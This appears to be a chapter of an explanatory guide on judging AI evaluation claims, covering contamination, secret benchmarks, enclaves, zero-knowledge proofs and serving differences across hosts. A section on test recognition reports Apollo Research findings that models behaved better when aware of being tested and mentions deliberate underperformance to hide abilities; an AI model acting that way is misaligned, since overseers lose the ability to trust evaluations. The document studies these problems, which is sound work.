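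As with invoices, the rule for counting success matters. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. A model that met two-thirds of the requirements on every project could therefore still score zero. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score on the index's 240 projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead.

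### When the model has seen the questions

A test can also stop measuring an ability because its answers have become available. This contamination can happen without any dishonesty, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the benchmark itself, a paper that quotes it or a forum where people discuss the solutions. If the test's makers took their questions from an old exam, the exam may have been online for years. Less obviously, when developers keep the training methods that raise a benchmark score and discard the others, their models gradually come to fit that benchmark, even if no question from it enters the training data.

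A simple calculation shows how much direct contamination could matter. Suppose a model gets a share $p$ of unfamiliar questions right and has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test. If the memorised questions are no easier than the rest, its score will be

$$c+(1-c)p,$$

which is $c(1-p)$ too high. With a fifth of the answers memorised, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 68%, while one with a true accuracy of 95% would score 96%. Contamination therefore tends to flatter weaker models more, and can make them look closer to the best ones than they are.

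Developers can search their training data for the test questions, but outsiders rarely have that data. Outsiders can instead check whether a model can complete a question from its first few words, or reproduce a canary string, a unique piece of random text that the test's makers put in their files. A model that can do either was probably trained on those files, but a model that can do neither may still have learned the answers from a paraphrase.

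A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. According to Bean and colleagues, models do significantly worse on new questions that resemble those in GSM8K, and contamination is the likely reason. The size of such a drop applies only to the model and test measured. Harder questions could also lower the score, so the testers have to establish separately that the new questions are as hard as the originals.

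Epoch AI ran into this difficulty with the video game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly ten years old, so models have been trained on a great deal of text about it. To see whether this explained their success, researchers also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, with top human players winning an estimated 95% of their games, compared with 85% in the original. The result suggests that Astra wasn't relying only on what it had learned from text about the game, but the higher score doesn't show that it plays the sequel better.

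### Private, new and rotating tests

Testers can keep the questions private, write new ones for each test, or regularly replace those that have become known. Private questions stay useful longer, but any company that runs a model on its own servers receives the questions during the test, so the tester has to trust it.

Questions that nobody has answered yet offer stronger protection against memorised answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present a test of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Models trained only on data from before that date could not have memorised the solutions, and the test needs no answer key. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI points out that the latest published training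 data cutoff of any model it has tested was June 2026, before any of the problems were solved. Readers still have to rely on the developers for the cutoff dates. Later models may learn the published solutions, so those problems will need replacing.

For most businesses, new questions are easier to find. The building firm could test the invoice reader on bills that arrived after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. But if the questions keep changing, scores from May and November may differ because the November bills were harder. Testers can allow for this by running an unchanged model on both sets.

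### The price of secrecy

The more secret a test is, the fewer people can find its mistakes. FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 was tested, is a serious example. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample led Epoch AI to estimate that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

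The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Scores published before that date, including both sides' figures in the dispute over o3, came from the uncorrected version.

Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public, so outsiders can't repeat the review. Secrecy probably wasn't the only cause of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so few people could have checked the answers even if they had been public. Still, many mathematicians and rival AI companies would have had a reason to look. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing the size of the correction, but readers had to wait for the test's owner to find the errors.

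A tester can reduce this risk by paying independent specialists to check the whole test in confidence, and by releasing old questions once new ones have replaced them. Publishing a few examples is less useful. Examples show what kind of questions the test contains, but 12 problems are far too few to estimate the error rate of the rest.

### When the model recognises a test

Even if the questions are secret and the answer key is correct, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that some kinds of misconduct became more common after Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test in two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

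Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had run a related experiment with OpenAI on the older model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in another trial, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning could change its behaviour for other reasons, but because removing and inserting the remarks had opposite effects, the more likely explanation is that the model behaved better when it recognised it was being tested.

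Apollo Research, itself an outside tester, uses these results to argue that outside testers need access to models' internal workings. It would benefit from that access, but neither experiment would have been possible without it.

If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, its behaviour in ordinary use could be worse than a good result suggests. This matters most for claims about conduct, such as "the assistant never hides its mistakes". It matters less for reading invoices, where the model has little apparent reason to try harder in a test and a test invoice can look exactly like a real one. A model could also do worse on purpose, for instance to hide a dangerous ability, and the test would then understate what it can do.

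### Matching a claim to a test

A reader can compare a claim with the test behind it in three steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that states the task, the population (the cases and people it covers), the conditions and the comparison.
2. Describe what the tester actually did under the same four headings.
3. Wherever the two differ, look for evidence that the difference doesn't matter, run a further test, or narrow the claim.

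Suppose the salesperson for the invoice reader tells the building firm that the product "can replace the clerk who enters your bills" and cites the test on ten photographed bills as evidence.

| | Claim | Test | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Enter every field of a bill | Read the grand total | Score all the fields, and count the bills that are entirely right |
| Population | All of next year's bills | Ten photographed bills from October 2026 | Draw a larger random sample that covers every supplier and type of bill |
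| Conditions | Daily use, with whatever version is then on sale | Version 4.2.1, with a 60-second limit for each bill | Test in the firm's own accounting system, and again after each update |
| Comparison | As good as the clerk | No comparison with a clerk | Have a clerk enter the same bills under normal time pressure |

The firm may already have part of the comparison, because two clerks read each of the ten bills separately before agreeing on the reference answers. If the tester kept their original readings, the firm can count how often each clerk was wrong. Until it has better evidence, the firm can rely only on the narrower claim that version 4.2.1 correctly read the grand total on seven of ten photographed bills from October 2026.

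## Can a result be verified while the model and the test stay secret?

To test the invoice reader, the testing firm had to send ten photographed bills to the developer's servers. If the firm wants to reuse those bills next year, it has to trust the developer not to keep them or train on them. It could avoid this by running the model on its own machines. But then the developer would have to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them would have the product. Someone who later reads that the product scored 70% sees neither the weights nor the bills, and has to trust both companies about the result.

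Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the conflict between developer and evaluator a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when

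$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

so that each side needs something the other wants to keep.

Besides guarding the weights, owners may want to hide the model's internal design, how they trained it and how its safeguards work. Evaluators keep their questions secret, and sometimes their scoring method, since a developer who knows the method can train a model to satisfy it. If the test is about cyberattacks or weapons, the questions themselves can be dangerous.

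Evaluators need to know exactly which version of a model they tested, but its owner may prefer to be vague, because the version that does best in an audit is not always the one that sells best. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. They also argue that existing arrangements protect evaluators poorly. For example, OpenAI's o3 was never tested on the fully secret part of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, because running it through OpenAI's servers would have exposed the questions.

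Evaluators usually rely on a contract in which the developer promises not to record the test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the questions can still leak into training data by accident. Developers rarely give evaluators the weights instead, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

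### How an enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. They can also run one program and claim to have run another. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates to prevent both.

The chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only encrypted data.

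Before sending secrets to an enclave, an outsider needs to know which software is running inside. Remote attestation provides this information:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control.
2. The outsider sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the maker's certificate, checks that the random number is the right one, and compares the hashes with the expected values.

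The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The expected hashes come from the software's public source code. If building that code always produces exactly the same file, anyone can build it, hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the report. If each build produces a slightly different file, the outsider can tell that the enclave runs some fixed program, but not which one.

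To check that a program is safe, somebody has to read its source code as well as verify its hash, because a program that sends every test question to the developer would still have a valid hash.

### An audit that anyone can check

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to design a test with a publicly checkable result. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
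2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation of the software and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation.
4. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
6. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the test data. The hardware signs these hashes together with the result.
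7. The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.
8. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log. It then signs each answer together with the model's hash and the audit result.

The statement in the log has the form

$$A = \text{Sign}\big(S,\; H(M),\; H(C),\; H(D),\; R\big),$$

where $S$ identifies the enclave's software, $H$ is a hash function, $M$ is the model, $C$ and $D$ are the test code and data, and $R$ is the result. Readers can check that a model with this hash got this result on a test with this hash, without seeing either.

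The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time supported only ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Schnabl and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and stored each of its weights in 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the test on three setups without enclaves.

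| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores | Same price per hour | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself doesn't seem to have affected accuracy. With 500 questions, each MMLU score has a margin of about 4.4 points either way, so the first three are indistinguishable. The GPU's 58.9% may not be comparable, because it probably leaves out answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The paper also gives 54.6% for the GPU setup. Leaving out unreadable answers raises the enclave's score to 57.4%.

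The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary processor cores. Based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and it was about 110 times slower. They report the cost ratio to the GPU as 21.7, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave.

These ratios matter less for a test than for everyday use. A test of 100,000 tokens would take the enclave about 15 hours and cost $5.80. The limit on model size was a bigger obstacle, because the model had to be compressed before it could be tested. The design also allows the compression to happen inside an enclave, which proves that the compressed model came from the original. But the score still applies only to the compressed model, so a developer who sells the original needs separate evidence that the two perform alike.

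### The double-blind pilot

Llama-3.1-8B and the three benchmarks were public, so the prototype had no real secrets to protect. The same was true of an earlier trial in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the non-profit worked with staff from the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute to run GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. The test had five rows of data.

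On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. Two organisations tested it separately:

- AVERI, an American institute that studies and carries out AI audits, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts tried to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things.
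- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. The tests measured safety, but an accuracy test could work the same way.

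Both sides may want to hide program code as well as data, because Google's code for running the model and an evaluator's code for grading it can contain trade secrets. But neither side can safely approve a program it can't read. Attestable Audits largely avoids this problem, but the partners had to solve it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. For example, the list would include adding two tables of numbers but not sending data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code without reading all of it, because the hidden parts can't send the test questions out.

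OpenMined's software, PySyft, collects the files and runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. One side has to start and pay for the enclave, but that side's only special power is to switch it off.

The public learned that the method works, but not how safe the model is. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score. AVERI's director said AVERI took no payment for the work.

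Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Trask and colleagues cite measurements by NVIDIA that put the slowdown from using an enclave on an H100 at under 5%.

The pilot also fell short of its own design in three ways:

- Google could not rewrite the model's software to use only public components in the time available, so the evaluators could not inspect or check all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
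- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter more because the pilot ran on the cloud of Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. The uninspected code could in principle have copied the prompts out, unless another layer of the software stopped it.

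Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true only if the uninspected code and Google's verification service worked as intended. Even so, the prompts were much better protected than in an ordinary test, in which Google receives every prompt as plain text. Running the enclave at a different cloud company would strengthen the protection, though Google would then have to trust that company's machines with its weights.

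Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one GPU, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of linked machines as the next step.

Enclaves could also allow tests on data that nobody is allowed to publish, such as medical scans. MLCommons' MedPerf project tests medical AI on hospitals' own data and has recently started using enclaves. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and only 63% at another. A hospital with patients and scanners like those at the second institution would badly overestimate the model's accuracy if it knew only the 95% figure. NIST has started working with OpenMined on ways to run evaluations with private data and models.

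### Weaknesses of enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation that enclaves are meant to provide. Schnabl and colleagues mention three kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from traces the hardware leaves, such as patterns in the encrypted memory. In the second kind, the host machine interferes with the enclave while it runs. In the third, the host gives the enclave false information about where its data are stored. Chip makers can often fix such flaws, and users can then reject enclaves that lack the fix. But a fix can't make leaked questions secret again or show whether someone exploited the flaw before it became known, so results already signed by the affected chips are open to doubt.

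According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the H100's stated protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a particular concern when the data must be kept secret from the data centre's owner.

An auditor could run the same test in enclaves from several makers, which makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has an independent 1% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break all three to fake matching results, and the chance of that is one in a million. The attacker needs to break only one to steal the questions, and the chance of that is about 3%.

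The rest of the system can also leak. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI hosting companies and waited to see whether anyone used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. The enclave hardware didn't necessarily fail, since a leak like this could come from a part of the service outside the enclave. A host's use of enclaves therefore doesn't guarantee that prompts are safe with it.

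### Proving a score without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets one party, the prover, convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant could prove that they qualify without revealing their income. In general, the prover shows that they know a secret $w$ for which

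$$C(x, w) = y,$$

where $C$ is a calculation that everyone knows, $x$ is its public input and $y$ its public result. Here $x$ is the $30,000 limit, $w$ is the income and $y$ is "qualifies". For an AI model, $w$ is the weights, $x$ is a question and $y$ is the answer.

Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. The prover first breaks the calculation down into additions and multiplications, and turns the rules for every step into one equation between two polynomials. If every step is right, the two sides are equal everywhere. If any step is wrong, they are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree $d$ or less can agree at no more than $d$ points. The prover has to commit to the polynomials first. The checker then picks one of $p$ possible points at random and compares the two sides there. A false calculation passes with a probability of at most

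$$\frac{d}{p}.$$

With a degree of one million and about two billion possible points, this is about 0.05%. With $2^{124}$ points, as in one recent system, it is practically zero. Real systems are much more complicated, and they add random numbers so that the secret can't be worked out from the revealed values.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing their hash, $h$. It then runs the model on each question and proves that the answer came from weights with that hash. Finally, it combines the proofs into one statement about the score:

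$$H(W) = h \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i, W) = y_i\big] = a.$$

$W$ is the secret weights, $f(x_i, W)$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ is the reference answer, and $a$ is the accuracy. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The developer can do the last step in two ways. It can publish all the individual proofs together with the model's answers. Outsiders can then calculate other figures and might discover that a face recognition system with a good average does badly on some groups of people. But a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof that reveals only the score. This protects the model better but prevents outsiders from calculating other figures. Either way, outsiders learn the model's general type.

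The models in this experiment were tiny:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.1 s |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.4 s |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |

Proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT took longer than the larger image generator. Each proof for nanoGPT covered a single token and took 46 minutes. Proving the one-letter answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take 16 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

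### Proofs for larger models

Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes two newer systems, Solberg's own and Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
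|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of the progress. At FlashProve's speed, a test of 500 questions with up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one H100. By default, FlashProve checks only the next token after each passage, but that is enough for a question with a one-letter answer. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation.

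Some recent systems are slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 to 526 seconds on ordinary processors for three sizes of GPT-2, with just 16 tokens of text.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. A proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, so proofs for 500 such requests would cost $32. That is affordable for a test, but proving every customer's request would be expensive. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that someone could reconstruct them after about 20,000 proofs. He therefore recommends Sable for models with public weights.

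Both systems also change the model slightly. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly from one machine to another. A proof needs an exact calculation, so the developers convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. Sable's versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. Still, if a company proves the score of the whole-number version and sells the original, buyers need to know how the two differ.

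Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer commit to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds. But checking one path can miss an error elsewhere, and the proof reveals some of the weights.

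None of these systems hides an evaluator's questions from the developer, because the developer needs the questions to run the model and make the proof. A proof can keep the questions and weights secret from the public, but this solves only part of the mutual privacy problem.

The order of events can make up for some of this. If the developer publishes the hash of its weights before the evaluator sends the questions, the developer can't train the model on them without changing the hash. The score is then as trustworthy as if the questions had stayed secret, but the evaluator can't safely reuse the questions for a later model.

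### Hiding only the answers

*Hashmarks* (2023), by Paul Bricman, proposes a way to test models for dangerous knowledge. Experts write questions whose correct answers would be harmful to publish, and the auditor publishes each question with only a hash of its answer. A developer can then run its model in private, hash each output and count the matches. This keeps the model on the developer's machines and the answers with the experts and the auditor.

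The method requires very few resources, but it works only if there are too many possible answers for anyone to hash them all. Even with a deliberately slow hash function that takes a tenth of a second, one machine could try every six-digit number in about 28 hours. The random string that protects a sealed test set wouldn't help here, because the developer would need it to check its model's answers. Guessing also gets easier as AI models improve, since a good model can suggest a short list of likely answers.

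Hashes also require an exact match, so a right answer in the wrong format would fail, and the developer couldn't see why. The auditor still has to trust the developer's count of matches, unless the test runs in an enclave or comes with a proof.

### Choosing between the methods

| | What the reader must trust | Extra cost of computing | Largest model mentioned here | What the developer learns about the test |
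|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on the developer's servers | The developer and the tester | None | Any | All the questions |
| Enclave | The chip maker, the cloud company and whoever checked the code | Under 5% on an H100, by NVIDIA's figures; 2.2 times on ordinary processors | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Nothing, if the enclave and its software work as intended |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 40 to 50 times for Sable, which doesn't fully hide the weights | Llama 4 Maverick | All the questions |
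| Hashed answers | The developer's count | Almost none | Any | All the questions, plus any answers it can guess |

Of these methods, only an enclave helps a tester who wants to reuse secret questions. A zero-knowledge proof is better for a developer who wants to convince people who distrust the hardware, or who may want to check the score years later, when someone may have broken the security of today's chips. The mathematics behind FlashProve's proofs has passed a computer check, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that implement it, and a mistake in them could let a false proof through.

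### Questions, training data and the model on sale

All of these methods work on a bad test as well as on a good one. An enclave would have signed a score whether it was based on FrontierMath's faulty answers or the corrected ones. But if independent specialists review a secret test in confidence, they can sign its hash, which lets readers see that the hash in the public log belongs to a reviewed test.

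A developer could also have an enclave test ten versions of a model and publish only the best result. The public log in Attestable Audits would reveal the other nine, provided that every version was logged.

An enclave keeps the questions secret during the test, but the model may already have learned them from an earlier leak. In the double-blind pilot, AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, written by people who had signed non-disclosure agreements. That is good protection, but outsiders have to rely on MLCommons for it. Searching the model's training data would be a more direct check. In a demonstration by OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI, outsiders used PySyft to examine a language model's unpublished training data without receiving a copy. Cryptographic proofs could in principle also cover training data, but Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research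 so far is about proving a model's answers, with much less on its data and training.

Finally, the tested model may not be the one that customers get. An attestation or proof contains the hash of the tested weights, but this helps customers only if they can compare it with the hash of the model that answers them. Attestable Audits includes a step for this comparison, but it requires the developer to serve customers from an enclave too. The double-blind pilot used an enclave only for the test, and customers reach Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through Google's ordinary servers.

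## Is the system in use the one that was tested?

Most buyers of AI products, like the customers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, can't check that the system they use is the one that evaluators tested. A system can change in many ways after a test without anyone intending to deceive. Halden Testing's fictional score of 70% applies to InvoiceReader 4.2.1, running the model Quillon 2 on its developer's servers, on 3 November. By spring the building firm might be using a different system under the same name:

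- The host has stored the weights less precisely, say in 8 bits per number instead of 16.
- The integrator has moved the model to another host, whose software does the calculations differently.
- The integrator has rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each user's input.
- Someone has added a web search, or a privacy filter that also hides the suppliers' bank details.
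- The developer has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.
- One of these companies has updated its part without telling anyone.

The effect of such a change is hard to predict. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their 8-bit versions. Most scores barely changed and a few rose, but Llama 3 8B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. Fine-tuning can affect tasks unrelated to the new examples. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned the same model on programming examples, which changed its continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for a statistical test to detect.

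The software used to run a model, called serving software, can change its measured accuracy even when nothing else changes. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks with six serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same. The median gap between the best and worst program was 3.3 percentage points. The largest was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model that solved 78.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama.

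Serving programs round and add numbers in slightly different ways. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can change with it. These changes should help about as often as they hurt, so a loss of 16.6 points on 1,319 questions probably has another cause. Pape and colleagues also found that the programs' default settings differ.

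### Who holds the data

Each party in the deployment chain could tell the next one what it changed, but often has a reason not to.

| Party | Data it holds | What the next party needs | Why it may not pass this on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Origin of the documents and labels, known errors | Provenance, and any overlap with public tests | Privacy, licences, or no record |
| Developer | Weights, training records, full test results | Exact version, recommended settings, item-level results | Trade secrets, or unflattering results |
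| Host | Precision, serving software, output limits, error logs | The same details, with the date of each change | They show how the host cuts costs |
| Integrator | System prompt, filters, document converter, its own tests | A list of changes, and results on similar documents | The prompt is valuable, and the test documents belong to other customers |
| Deploying organisation | Real inputs, corrections, complaints | Known weaknesses, and when to check by hand | Fear of liability, or nobody keeps count |
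| User | Which answers turned out wrong | Error reports, which go back up the chain | No time, or no easy way to report |

### The same weights at different hosts

Anyone may run an open-weight model, so customers can often choose between a dozen hosts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, received complaints that the model handled tool calls badly at some hosts. A tool call is a request for another program to do something, such as run a search, and the model must write it in a fixed format.

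Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host. It measures how often the host's model makes a tool call when Moonshot's own service does, expressed as an F1 score, and what share of the calls have a valid format. These are some of the results for one version of the model on 15 November 2025:

| Host | Tool calls | Valid format | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
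| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

The model's answers are partly random, and Moonshot's service agreed with itself only 84% of the time on average, so 80% agreement is better than it looks. Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi K2, so it gains if they look bad, but it has published half of the requests for others to rerun.

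*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account published by vLLM, shows how correct weights can produce such poor results. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to serve models. The first run produced only 218 valid tool calls out of more than 1,200 possible. The main fault was in the prompt template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM had dropped a setting, so the text lacked the marker for the start of the model's turn. The model often continued the user's message instead of answering it.

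Fixes to the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a component that vLLM lacked. The company's published scores therefore measured the weights together with software that other hosts didn't have.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks that the company has since released. They take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is little computing time for a host but a lot for a small customer.

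Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports similar gaps in independent comparisons by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and hosts. In August 2025 the median score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition ranged from 36.7% to 93.3% across hosts. The lowest score came from a host that sells compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because its older version of vLLM did not apply the customer's setting for maximum reasoning effort. Microsoft fixed this within days and the score rose to 93.3%, so a customer's test of the model on Azure from the beginning of the month would have been outdated by the end of it.

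Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this into a regular index in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then gives every host the same three tests:

- tool calls (500 questions, three times each)
- scientific reasoning (250 questions, ten times each)
- recall from long documents (25 questions, ten times each)

A host's index is its average score as a percentage of the reference. In late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, ten of the 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b had an index between 97% and 104%, three were between 90% and 93%, Together AI was at 81%, and Google Vertex was at 78%. Price was a poor predictor of a host's index. CoreWeave, the cheapest host per task, matched the reference, while Together AI cost almost five times as much as CoreWeave.

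Many of the causes are ordinary. For another model, GLM-5.2, some hosts cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored half the reference score or less on the scientific questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists hosts that returned empty answers, refused requests when busy or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, a routing service failed to pass the reasoning setting on to Amazon correctly, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort. Epoch AI also found that hosts serve new models, which people most want to test, noticeably worse than established ones.

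### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

A developer that serves its own model can also fall short of its test results. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, marked the problem as resolved on 17 September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three overlapping faults in its infrastructure:

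1. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
2. On 25 August a faulty setting made some models insert unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
3. New code released around the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

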